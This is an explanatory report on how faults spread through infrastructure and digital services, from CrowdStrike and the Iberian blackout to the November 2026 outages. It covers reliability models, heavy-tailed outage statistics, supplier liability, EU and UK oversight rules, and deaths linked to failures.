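The table compares the main accidents, ordered roughly by how the fault spread. The row for the US ground stop is based on what the FAA's administrator told Congress on 1 December 2026, when his findings were still preliminary.

| Case | Trigger | What carried the fault | Why the fallback failed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
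| US pilot notices, January 2023 | Staff deleted files by mistake | Automatic copying between databases | The backups copied the deletion | Engineers rebuilt the databases |
| UK flight plans, August 2023 | One unusual but valid flight plan | The same program on both processors | The backup stopped on the same plan | Engineers isolated the plan |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty data file | Immediate release to every machine | Restarted computers read the file again | Customers repaired their computers |
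| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A change to database permissions | A file sent to the whole network | The software did not keep the last good file | Engineers sent out an old file |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A daily peak with extra traffic and missing servers | Users moved from failed servers to working ones | The working servers had the same defect | Engineers held back traffic and restored older code |
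| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | Two programs acted in an unlucky order | Services that needed the database, then queues of repeated requests | All three updating programs got stuck | Engineers restored the address and limited requests |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | A new router in Arkansas | Connection attempts | The flood reached backup lines too | L3Harris blocked two sites |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a filter | Routing information | The repair network used the same core | Staff went to the routers and reversed the change |
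| Optus, November 2023 | An upgrade on another network | Routing information | About 90 routers hit the same limit | Staff reconnected the routers |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Power plants cut output or disconnected | Rising voltage | Cutting off customers did not lower the voltage | Engineers restarted the grid in stages |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | A large automated sale | Prices and trading volume | Many of the usual buyers withdrew | A five-second pause, at least for futures |
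| False missile warning, June 1980 | A faulty chip | Messages to other command posts | It worked | Officers checked the sensors' own data |
| UK passport gates, May 2024 | A network ran short of capacity | One network for gates and desks | It worked, but slowly | Engineers restored the network |

Most of the fallbacks that failed shared something with the main system, such as its data, program or network. The two that worked were the missile sensors' direct line and the border officers' laptops, and neither depended on the part that had failed. But these 13 accidents can't show how often fallbacks fail, because incidents in which a fallback works well are usually left out of such a list. For example, the FAA's stopgap for pilot notices worked twice in early 2025, and neither outage stopped flights nationwide.

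### Five ways to spread

The same flaw may reach many computers at once, as when CrowdStrike sent one bad file to millions of them. When a server fails, its users may move to the servers still running and add to their load, as happened at Microsoft. In a message flood, the equipment itself produces the traffic. When working equipment disconnects to protect itself, conditions get worse for whatever stays connected, as happened with Spanish power plants. Programs may also keep reacting to each other even when no part is broken, as in the Flash Crash.

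Several accidents spread by more than one path. At Optus, a flood of messages triggered the same protective limit on many routers. In the Amazon outage, a shared flaw held up the first repair, and overload caused most of the later delay. The Ohio blackout of 2003 spread both through load moving elsewhere and through protective disconnection. The British passport failure fits none of the five paths well, because the gates and the desks simply needed the same network.

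The grouping is still useful because the remedy depends more on how a fault spreads than on the industry. The British flight-plan failure has more in common with CrowdStrike's than with the American ground stop of 2026, even though the British and American cases both concerned air traffic control.

### How much a second unit helps

Suppose that a service has two units, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is

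0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million days, which is about 2,700 years. Reliability engineers correct this figure with the *beta-factor*, the share of a unit's failures that also strike the other unit. If it is 10 per cent, the two kinds of double failure have these probabilities:

shared failures: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

separate failures that coincide: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081.

Together they come to about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. The second unit makes the service ten times as reliable as one unit alone, compared with a thousand times in the simple calculation. A third unit would add almost no reliability, because in this model a shared failure affects every unit.

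For hardware, engineers often estimate the beta-factor with a checklist that asks, for example, whether the units share a room or a maintenance crew. There is no accepted equivalent for software. Two copies of one program have a beta-factor close to 100 per cent for programming errors when they receive the same input, as with Britain's two flight-plan processors.

A separately written program should do better. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how much better. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile defence system. They worked from the same specification and did not cooperate. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more inputs.

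Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard and that each program fails on a tenth of those but never on an easy one. Each program then fails on

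0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs,

and two separately written programs both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of inputs.

That is once in 10,000 again, even though the programmers never spoke to each other.

Supporters of separately written software criticised the experiment, which used students and one fairly small program. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the approach was useless, and their result does not show that it is. A separately written second program might have handled the awkward flight plan that British air traffic control received, but the backup was a copy of the first program and was bound to fail too. The experiment is a good reason not to estimate the chance of two programs failing together by multiplying their separate probabilities of failure.

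### How far a cascade runs

The simplest model of a cascade is a *branching process*, in which each failure causes r more on average. One initial failure causes r others, those cause r × r, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

| Further failures caused by each one (r) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If r is above 1, the cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail. When r is just below 1, a small reduction prevents far more failures than the same reduction would at a lower r. Lowering r from 0.99 to 0.9 avoids 90 expected failures, while lowering it from 0.59 to 0.5 avoids less than half of one.

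Operators would have trouble telling from a year of small incidents whether each failure causes an average of 0.9 or 0.99 further failures, because most incidents are small in both cases. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the first failure causes no others 41 per cent of the time at 0.9 and 37 per cent at 0.99.

*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) uses 14 years of records from a North American electricity company. It groups 10,942 automatic line outages into cascades by their timing. A gap of an hour or more between outages started a new cascade, and a shorter gap of more than a minute started a new generation within the same cascade. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent stopped at the first generation.

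The other 1,098 cascades had 2,426 later generations between them. Since each cascade has one last generation, 2,426 − 1,098 = 1,328 of the later generations led to another. The chance of continuing was therefore

1,098 ÷ 6,687 = 16 per cent after the first generation

1,328 ÷ 2,426 = 55 per cent after a later one.

A cascade that had already spread once was thus more than three times as likely to spread again, and a model with a single r leaves out this increase. One reason may be that each loss weakens the grid. Another is that a storm can damage lines all afternoon, and sorting failures by time puts these common-cause failures in the same cascade. In 23 per cent of the steps between generations, the line that failed had just returned to service.

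### Two systems that need each other

A power grid needs a communications network to control it, and the communications network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each node, such as a power station or a computer, has one partner in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and the node itself stays connected to the main surviving part of its own network.

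Removing some nodes at random breaks pieces off the first network. The nodes in those pieces stop working, and so do their partners in the second network. This breaks pieces off the second network, which stops more nodes in the first. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

If each node has k links on average, a single random network holds together as long as more than 1/k of its nodes remain. Two dependent networks need more than 2.4554/k. With four links per node, these thresholds are 25 and 61 per cent. The model's equations then give the following results:

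| Nodes removed at the start | Nodes still working in a single network | Nodes still working in each dependent network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |

As nodes are removed, the single network shrinks gradually, but the dependent pair collapses completely when the share removed reaches between 38 and 39 per cent. Engineers who tested the pair by removing 10 or 30 per cent of its nodes would see no sign of this. A few highly connected hubs help a single network withstand random failures, but in the model they make a dependent pair more vulnerable, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner and stop when the partner does.

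The main objection is that electricity doesn't behave like this, because when a line fails, its current moves to other paths, which may be far away. In the records that Dobson and colleagues studied, 60 per cent of steps from one generation of failures to the next went beyond the same line and its neighbours, and half covered more than 100 miles.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well lost connections predict the size of a blackout. They removed nodes from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid, then compared the loss of connections to generators with the size of the blackout in a simulation based on simplified laws of electricity. Lost connections could account for 23 per cent of the variation in blackout size overall (a correlation of 0.477), and 4 per cent when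 nodes failed at random (0.21), which is the closest case to an accident. Many disturbances that cut few connections caused very large blackouts. Because the blackouts were simulated, the test compares a crude model with a better one rather than with real events.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) challenged the conclusion that dependence does harm. It linked a model of the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communications network and made 5 per cent of the nodes fail. Adding links between the two networks made the grid sturdier, even when a loss of power could disable communications nodes, because the control centre could see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before they failed. More links did harm only when losing a communications node immediately stopped the power equipment attached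 to it. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) also found that a model needs the equations of power flow, and presented a control method that limits such cascades.

The sudden collapse in Buldyrev and colleagues' model therefore shows the danger of one kind of dependence, but it is a poor forecast of how a real grid would behave. How far a fault spreads depends a good deal on what equipment does when it loses contact. If Amazon's virtual servers had shut down when the physical machines they ran on lost their leases in October 2025, the outage would have been far worse. Batteries at communications sites also help limit a failure, because they give operators time to act after the power fails and before they lose control of the grid.

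### What stops each path, and what it costs

| Path | What can stop it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same flaw everywhere | Different software in the backup, or a delay before changes reach it | A second program to write and maintain |
| Moved load | Spare capacity, or refusing some requests early | Idle equipment, or users turned away |
| Message flood | Limits where messages enter, and partitions | Some legitimate traffic blocked |
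| Protective disconnection | Relays that tolerate brief spikes, and automatic voltage control | Extra equipment, and some risk of damage to it |
| Feedback between programs | A pause for everyone, or programs that take account of price | Delay for people who need to trade |

If a system runs two different programs so that they don't share flaws, engineers have to write both and update both whenever the rules change, and the programs may produce conflicting results. NASA's space shuttle had four main computers running the same program and a fifth running a program written by another company. In April 1981 NASA postponed the first launch by two days because the fifth computer could not synchronise with the others. The shuttle never needed the fifth computer in flight. A simple backup that does only the essential part of the job costs less, although users lose the other functions while it is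 running. Releasing updates in stages also limits the spread of shared flaws if the flaws appear early.

The spare capacity needed is easier to calculate. If n machines share work equally and must survive the loss of one, they can carry at most (n − 1)/n of their combined capacity. Two machines must therefore leave half their capacity idle, while ten must leave a tenth. This margin covers a single failure, but a defect like Microsoft's reduces every machine's capacity at once. Margins can also disappear without anyone noticing, as apparently happened on the Home Office's network.

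Partitions make spare capacity less efficient. Suppose 100 servers do work that needs 90, so the group can lose ten. If engineers divide them into ten cells of ten, each cell can lose only one. After a first failure, 9 of the other 99 servers are in the same cell, so the next failure has a 1 in 11 chance of overloading it. But an overloaded cell affects only a tenth of the users, whereas an eleventh failure in the undivided group could affect them all. Partitioning is therefore worthwhile if a total stoppage is much more than ten times as harmful as a partial one, which is probably true of hospitals and emergency calls. The boundaries between cells must also hold under pressure, and Microsoft's did not.

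Refusing load is a suitable response to an overload, but it can be the wrong one when a fault spreads in another way. Cutting off customers in time could have stopped the Ohio cascade of 2003, where lines were carrying too much current. It could not help in Spain in 2025, where lines were carrying too little. A rule that cuts demand in an emergency therefore needs to distinguish between the two conditions.

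A manual fallback can help whichever path a fault takes, if it does not depend on the failed system and staff know how to use it. It is slower, though, and even with practice NATS's staff could not have typed in flight plans at the normal rate. Practice shows whether a fallback works only if it covers the whole process, which the black-start tests at Spanish power stations did not. Drills can take little staff time. A hospital that gives 500 staff two two-hour drills a year on paper records uses 2,000 working hours, slightly more than one full-time job.

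### Safeguards that made matters worse

Perrow warned that safety devices can interact in unplanned ways. Amazon's health checks, which took working equipment out of service, and the overload limit at Optus both fit that warning. Reversing a recent change is normally a sensible first step, but at Knight Capital it spread the fault.

In each case, the safeguard would have helped if the diagnosis had been right. Engineers can't guarantee a correct diagnosis, but they can limit the damage from a wrong one. Suppose that 100 servers are running at 70 per cent of capacity, and that a health check may remove no more than 20 of them. Even if the check wrongly condemns every server, the remaining 80 carry

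70 ÷ 80 = 87.5 per cent

of their capacity, and the service continues. The price is that if 30 servers really are faulty, ten of them stay in use and give some users errors. Amazon announced a limit of this kind after its outage. A limit on automatic disconnection is harder to justify for a power plant, where the equipment left in use might catch fire.

### Why suppliers bear little of the loss

Many of these safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they could prevent, but the company that would pay for them often suffers only a small part of that harm. Suppose that a safeguard costs a supplier $2 million a year and would prevent an outage that has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year. The outage would cost customers $100 million and the supplier $5 million in refunds and lost business. The expected yearly saving is then

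customers: 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million

supplier: 0.1 × $5 million = $0.5 million.

The safeguard saves five times its price overall, but a supplier that counts only its own losses will not buy it.

Contracts create much of this gap. Cloud companies usually compensate customers for an outage with a credit on their bill, regardless of how much they lost in sales. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at roughly the fees paid. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of its claims to proceed, including one for gross negligence.

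There are reasonable arguments for capping a supplier's liability. A supplier cannot know whether a customer uses its product to run a blog or an airline, and unlimited liability would raise prices for both. Full compensation would also give customers less reason to maintain fallbacks. Even a company that bears the loss itself may take too little care, as Knight Capital did, because people find it hard to spend money on preventing a failure they have never seen.

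Customers add to the problem when they all make the same sensible choice. A bank that picks the most reliable cloud provider reduces its own risk. If every bank picks that provider, outages may be rarer, but each outage stops all the banks at once. A single bank gains little by choosing a different provider to protect the others, which is a strong argument for a regulator to look at the whole system.

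### What European and British law require

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK have begun to do this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, manage the risks and report major incidents. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used the registers to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that they named 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

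Cloudflare, which failed on the same day, was not on the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), noted that other suppliers arguably met the criteria. It suggested that supervisors might reach some of them indirectly, by examining how the designated companies manage their subcontractors. That would help with a supplier that subcontracts to a large cloud company, but not with one that sells directly to banks.

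A designated supplier faces yearly risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* put the initial number of EU supervisors at about 30, fewer than two for each supplier, although staff from national authorities join the examination teams. The supervisors can issue recommendations and penalise a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but they cannot penalise it simply for rejecting a recommendation. If it does, national authorities can ultimately tell financial firms to stop using the service, which would be hard to do with a major cloud provider. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would have over cloud companies even where the list included their EU subsidiaries.

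The law appears to address a real problem. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, and nearly a third began with a supplier's failure, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. The direct effect on clients was generally limited, so most were far from catastrophic.

Britain moved more slowly. A Bank of England committee warned in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the oversight powers in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. But according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, the rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has formally designated, and it designated none for the first 18 months, until July 2026.

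The first four suppliers that the UK Treasury designated as critical third parties were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November 2026 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total to remain small. These suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents (Bank of England, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*). British regulators can make and enforce rules for them (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). This is a more direct power than issuing recommendations, as the EU does.

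Microsoft came under this oversight in the same month that it began rolling out the defect behind its November outage. This is weak evidence about whether the regime works, because four months is a short time and the regulators oversee only services that are systemic for finance, which may not include email. Parliament's Treasury Committee has also said that, as financial firms come to rely on particular AI companies, the government may need to designate those companies too, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

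Neither regime makes suppliers compensate customers for their losses, so a supplier's own cost from a failure is still lower than the total cost. Oversight may narrow that gap by forcing suppliers to look for weaknesses and spend money fixing them. Hospitals and airlines that use the same services as financial firms may also benefit, but financial regulators will not necessarily prioritize the failures that would hurt a hospital most.

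Under both regimes, banks remain responsible for their own continuity. Libnanews' *Banks* reported that the European Central Bank plans a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers as part of its priorities for 2027 to 2029. The review would examine whether a bank can maintain or restore its critical functions when a supplier fails. Form3, which processes payments, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one stops. A bank that can't afford this could still decide which few functions must survive and rehearse running them without its main supplier.

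## How often such accidents happen and how much harm they can do

Whether rules and safeguards like these are worth their cost depends on how often large failures happen and how much harm they do. In November 2026 many Americans suspected that such failures had suddenly become more common. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* listed nine that made headlines within six days:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
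|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | A software defect, extra traffic and missing servers |
| 13 November | FAA | Radio and radar links | A newly installed router |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and personnel software | Programs at a backup site wrote to the live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | AI services | No details |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' messages and aircraft weight data | No details |
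| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple | Online storage, payments and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customer sign-in | No details |

Other lists were longer. Protos (2026) included the National Weather Service, whose website was down for about an hour on 17 November. The New Indian Express' *Who's minding the tolling bells?* added a Delta Air Lines failure on 22 November that delayed more than 2,000 flights. Press reports linked none of the nine failures to an attack, and linked only the National Security Agency's failure to the patching of security flaws.

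### Could so many failures be a coincidence?

Senator Josh Hawley said that if the week of tech outages was all a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to Financial Express' *America's week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours*. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency as the cause. Herbert Lin of Stanford, who counted six failures at the time, thought a common agent was very unlikely but could not rule one out.

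The *Poisson distribution* gives the chance of each number of events when they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is m a week, the chance of exactly k in a given week is

mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Adding up the chances for six, seven, eight and so on gives these results:

| Average rate of major outages | Chance of six or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
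|---|---|---|
| 12 a year | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 a week | 6 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 2 a week | 1.7% | 58% |
| 3 a week | 8% | 99% |

Marlin is right if major outages happen about once a month, but wrong if they happen three times a week. At three a week, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one week in a year will have nine or more.

The rate depends on what counts as a major outage. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cited a tracker that recorded 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every 17 days. Cloudflare's *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026) reported more than 180 internet disruptions worldwide in 2025, or about 3.5 a week, but that count included storms, cut cables and deliberate government shutdowns.

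The November lists had no fixed rule for what to include. They put a nationwide ground stop beside sign-in problems at a hotel chain, and the hotel problems might not have made the national news in a quieter week. Some lists also counted one failure several times. Complaints about Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank rose on 16 November, but NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* noted that these complaints may reflect payments involving Chase. Bank of America said its own systems had worked normally, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians*.

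A stricter list would include only the Microsoft and FAA failures. If failures that large happen three times a year, two will fall in the same week about once every 12 years, so the coincidence is unusual but hardly a sign of a hidden cause.

Counts that apply the same rule every week are better evidence. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said his team had compared the week with the previous 52 and found outages "up a little bit", but he gave no figures. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports that Downdetector, which collects complaints from users, received nearly 6 million from Americans in the week to 16 November. That was the most in a year, though a few other weeks had more services with problems. The article also cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found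 no worse run of outages since August 2013. These findings are compatible if the number of failures was fairly ordinary but two of them were very large.

### A higher rate without a common fault

The Poisson calculation assumes a steady rate. If the average rises from one outage a week to two, a week with six or more becomes 28 times as likely, even though each outage still has its own cause. Hurried patching could raise the average. It may also rise before the holiday shopping season, because many companies avoid changing their systems during the season and may fit more changes in beforehand. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) similarly argued that the failures were separate but shared underlying weaknesses, such as ageing equipment and reliance on a few suppliers.

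Researchers also disagreed about the timing of blackouts. Weron and Simonsen found in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* that the gaps between North American blackouts did not fit a Poisson process with a constant rate. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) showed in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* that the gaps did fit a Poisson process if its rate changed slowly over the years. They found no evidence against the triggers being random.

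It is harder to tell whether outages are becoming more common over the long term. The cloud tracker recorded 44 outages from January 2020 to the end of 2025, or about seven a year, and another 18 in 2026 by 10 November. At the earlier rate, the chance of 18 or more by that date would be about 1 in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the increase. However, the tracker may have recorded recent outages more completely, and the companies have grown. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) found that outages per data centre had fallen for the fifth year running. Both trends could be real if there are more data centres and more of the outages start outside them. In late 2025, experts quoted in The Week's *Blackouts* thought that outages were not more frequent but reached further, because a few companies now run so much of the internet.

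### Why the largest failure so far is a poor guide

Blackout sizes have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which means that very large blackouts are rare but much more common than the small ones would suggest. One blackout can easily be a hundred times as large as another.

Carreras and colleagues studied 22 years of blackout records, from 1984 to 2006. The table scales their results for the western North American grid to 200 years. Its last column shows how many blackouts there would be if the number kept falling as quickly as it does between 500 and 1,000 MW, by a factor of 1.8 for each extra 500 MW.

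| Blackouts larger than | Number in 200 years, based on the records | Number with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 441 | 441 |
| 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 |
| 5,000 MW | 45 | 2 |
| 10,000 MW | 18 | 0.005 |

Judging by the records, blackouts above 10,000 MW seem to happen once every 11 years. A planner who assumed a thin-tailed distribution of blackout sizes would expect one only about every 38,000 years.

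The large blackouts roughly follow a *power law*, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α). For the western grid α was about 1, so doubling the size halves the chance. If this pattern continued unchanged for another 22 years, the chance of a blackout at least twice as large as any in the first 22 would be

1 ÷ (1 + 2^α) = 1 ÷ 3.

A much larger blackout is possible on the western grid. The worst in the records was 30,390 MW, while the whole grid carries about 150,000 MW and has never failed completely.

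Carreras and colleagues also estimated risk, meaning probability times cost. Blackouts above 1,000 MW carried about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW, assuming that cost rises faster than size because large blackouts last longer. If cost is only proportional to size, the ratio was less than three. When the researchers added one imaginary blackout of the entire grid to the records, the first ratio rose from 12 to 55, so an event that has never happened can dominate the estimate.

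For the same reason, most years make the risk look lower than it is over the long run, and a few make it look much higher. The average western blackout was about 1,500 MW, but in two years out of three the average for the year would be below 1,000 MW.

Local networks show the same pattern. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, found values of α between 0.71 and 1.44 at five American utilities. At three of them α was below 1. A pure power law with α below 1 has no finite average, so the recorded average never settles, however many years of data are added. Real blackouts have a maximum size, but even when Ahmad and Dobson set it at a month without power for every customer, estimating the average accurately would usually have taken centuries of records. They thought it unlikely that the largest possible blackout had already happened.

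The exact numbers are uncertain. The power law fitted Carreras and colleagues' eastern data poorly, and *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) cautioned that short records might have affected its results. Blackout records also include storm damage. But the general pattern seems reliable, because *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cited heavy tails in New Zealand, China, Norway and Europe as well as North America.

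The cause of the heavy tail is less certain. One explanation is that growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity until a blackout prompts upgrades, which keeps the grid close to a critical point, where failures spread widely. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation. It found a tail exponent (α) of 1.31 for the number of customers affected by US blackouts and 1.37 for the populations of US cities, and concluded that blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. If that is right, a heavy tail does not show that the grid is close to a critical point, but planners should still expect blackouts larger than any on record.

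### What is known about cloud and telephone outages

Public records of cloud and telephone outages are less complete than those of blackouts. American telephone companies must report large outages to the federal regulator, which keeps the reports confidential, and cloud companies choose how much to publish.

In 2025, 57 per cent of respondents to an Uptime Institute survey said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, and about 20 per cent said more than $1 million. Outages costing over $1 million were about a third as common as those costing over $100,000, which is consistent with a very heavy-tailed distribution of costs. But two points cannot establish a distribution, and the respondents estimated their own losses.

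The cost of even a single outage is uncertain. Four days after the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, the head of the Anderson Economic Group said it could cost more than $1 billion (Sottile, 2024, *What we know 4 days after a software update*). The insurance company Parametrix soon estimated that large American companies alone had lost $5.4 billion. For the Microsoft outage of November 2026, Anderson estimated total losses of $7 billion, while the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses of $300 million to $500 million. Both could be right, because insurance covers only part of the loss.

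The number of people who depend on one supplier limits the size of these outages. In 2022, Rogers could cut off its own 12 million customers, but not those of its rivals. A Microsoft outage could affect far more people, because the company has more than 450 million paid business subscriptions to Microsoft 365.

### Deaths and delayed care

On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus stopped many emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales for more than half a day. Ordinary calls still worked, so Optus was slow to notice. A review led by Kerry Schott later found that 455 emergency calls had failed.

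Optus initially reported four deaths among the people those callers were trying to help. South Australian police judged the outage unlikely to have contributed to one of these, a baby boy's death, because his grandmother had quickly got through on another phone. Later accounts attribute two or three deaths to the failure. Tracing the callers shows who died after a failed call, but not whether an ambulance would have saved them.

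The wider Optus outage of November 2023 prevented more people, over 2,000, from reaching emergency services, but investigators linked no deaths to it. A few minutes' delay is harmless in most emergencies but fatal in some, so with numbers this small, the death toll depends heavily on luck.

Blackouts kill in less obvious ways, and researchers can estimate the total by comparing actual deaths with the number normally expected. In a 2012 study, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell did this for New York City during the August 2003 blackout, using daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 and allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. They estimated that deaths from accidents rose by 122 per cent and deaths from disease by 25 per cent, or about 90 extra deaths in total. News reports had attributed only about 11 deaths to the blackout across all the affected states and Ontario.

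The estimated increases in deaths have wide margins, 28 to 287 per cent for accidents and 12 to 41 per cent for disease, but both ranges are entirely above zero. Deaths also did not fall below normal later in the month, as they would have if the blackout had only hastened deaths by a few days. The study cannot show which of the people who died would otherwise have lived.

Authorities and news organisations attributed about eight deaths to the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Three members of one family in Galicia died from generator fumes, a woman in Madrid died in a fire apparently started by a candle, and others who died had depended on electric breathing equipment. This count probably misses deaths from disease, which are harder to connect to a blackout. But multiplying it by the ratio found in New York would be wrong, because the Iberian blackout happened on a mild spring day and New York's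 happened in August heat.

The best study of the CrowdStrike failure measured disrupted services and did not attempt to count deaths. Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published it in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2025. They had already been scanning hospital services visible from the internet, so they could compare the day of the failure with the days around it. Of 2,232 American hospitals, 759 (34 per cent) lost at least one service. They counted 1,098 failed services, of which 239 directly concerned patients, such as health records and fetal monitoring. Most came back within six hours.

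CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" because the researchers had not checked whether the affected hospitals ran its software, and a separate Microsoft outage had occurred at about the same time. This is a fair objection to blaming CrowdStrike for every failed service, but the scans could not detect systems inside a hospital's own network, so they may also have missed many failures. Some care was certainly delayed. WSGW's *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages* reported that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston cancelled all non-urgent surgery, and that the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York postponed every procedure requiring anaesthesia. The number of patients who suffered lasting harm is unknown.

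### When a failure outlasts the reserves

Electricity, telephones, payments and water depend on each other. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, or diesel for generators if the grid fails. Filling stations need electricity to pump the diesel and a way to take payment for it. Engineers restarting a grid need telephones, but many mobile phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours.

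Reserves usually keep a short failure in one of these services from stopping the others. Once they run out, each failure can prolong the rest. Restoring Spain's transmission grid took about 15½ hours in April 2025. The 24 hours of backup power that investigators recommended for engineers' communications would cover one such restart. If the first attempt failed near the end and engineers had to begin again, they would need

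2 × 15.5 = 31 hours,

and would lose their telephones during the second attempt.

People can also use up reserves out of fear. In November 2026, rumours of a 90-day blackout spread so widely that Vice-President JD Vance publicly denied them. Some people began panic buying, although no supplies had failed.

Some experts think a long infrastructure failure could kill a huge number of people. In 2011 the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment examined a hypothetical blackout lasting up to two weeks across several German states. It concluded that within days the authorities would be unable to supply people with necessities, and that the result would be close to a national catastrophe. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress that the United States without its infrastructure might support only about 30 million people, a tenth of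 its population.

Graham's figure is a weak guide to accidents. It rests on a comparison with a past rural economy, and he was considering a nuclear explosion that would destroy electrical equipment across the country. Software faults usually leave the equipment intact. The relays that spread the Iberian blackout also protected transformers and generators from high voltage, which is a large part of why engineers could restore power within a day.

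The main reason to doubt that such accidents would cause mass deaths is that past failures were repaired quickly. Engineers ended every failure in the earlier comparison within hours or days, although some individual computers took longer to repair. Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute called digital infrastructure "remarkably resilient". People also adapt. When four power cables failed in Auckland in 1998, the city centre had no reliable supply for about five weeks, but there were no mass casualties. Most workers moved elsewhere or worked from home, which they could do because the rest of New Zealand still had electricity.

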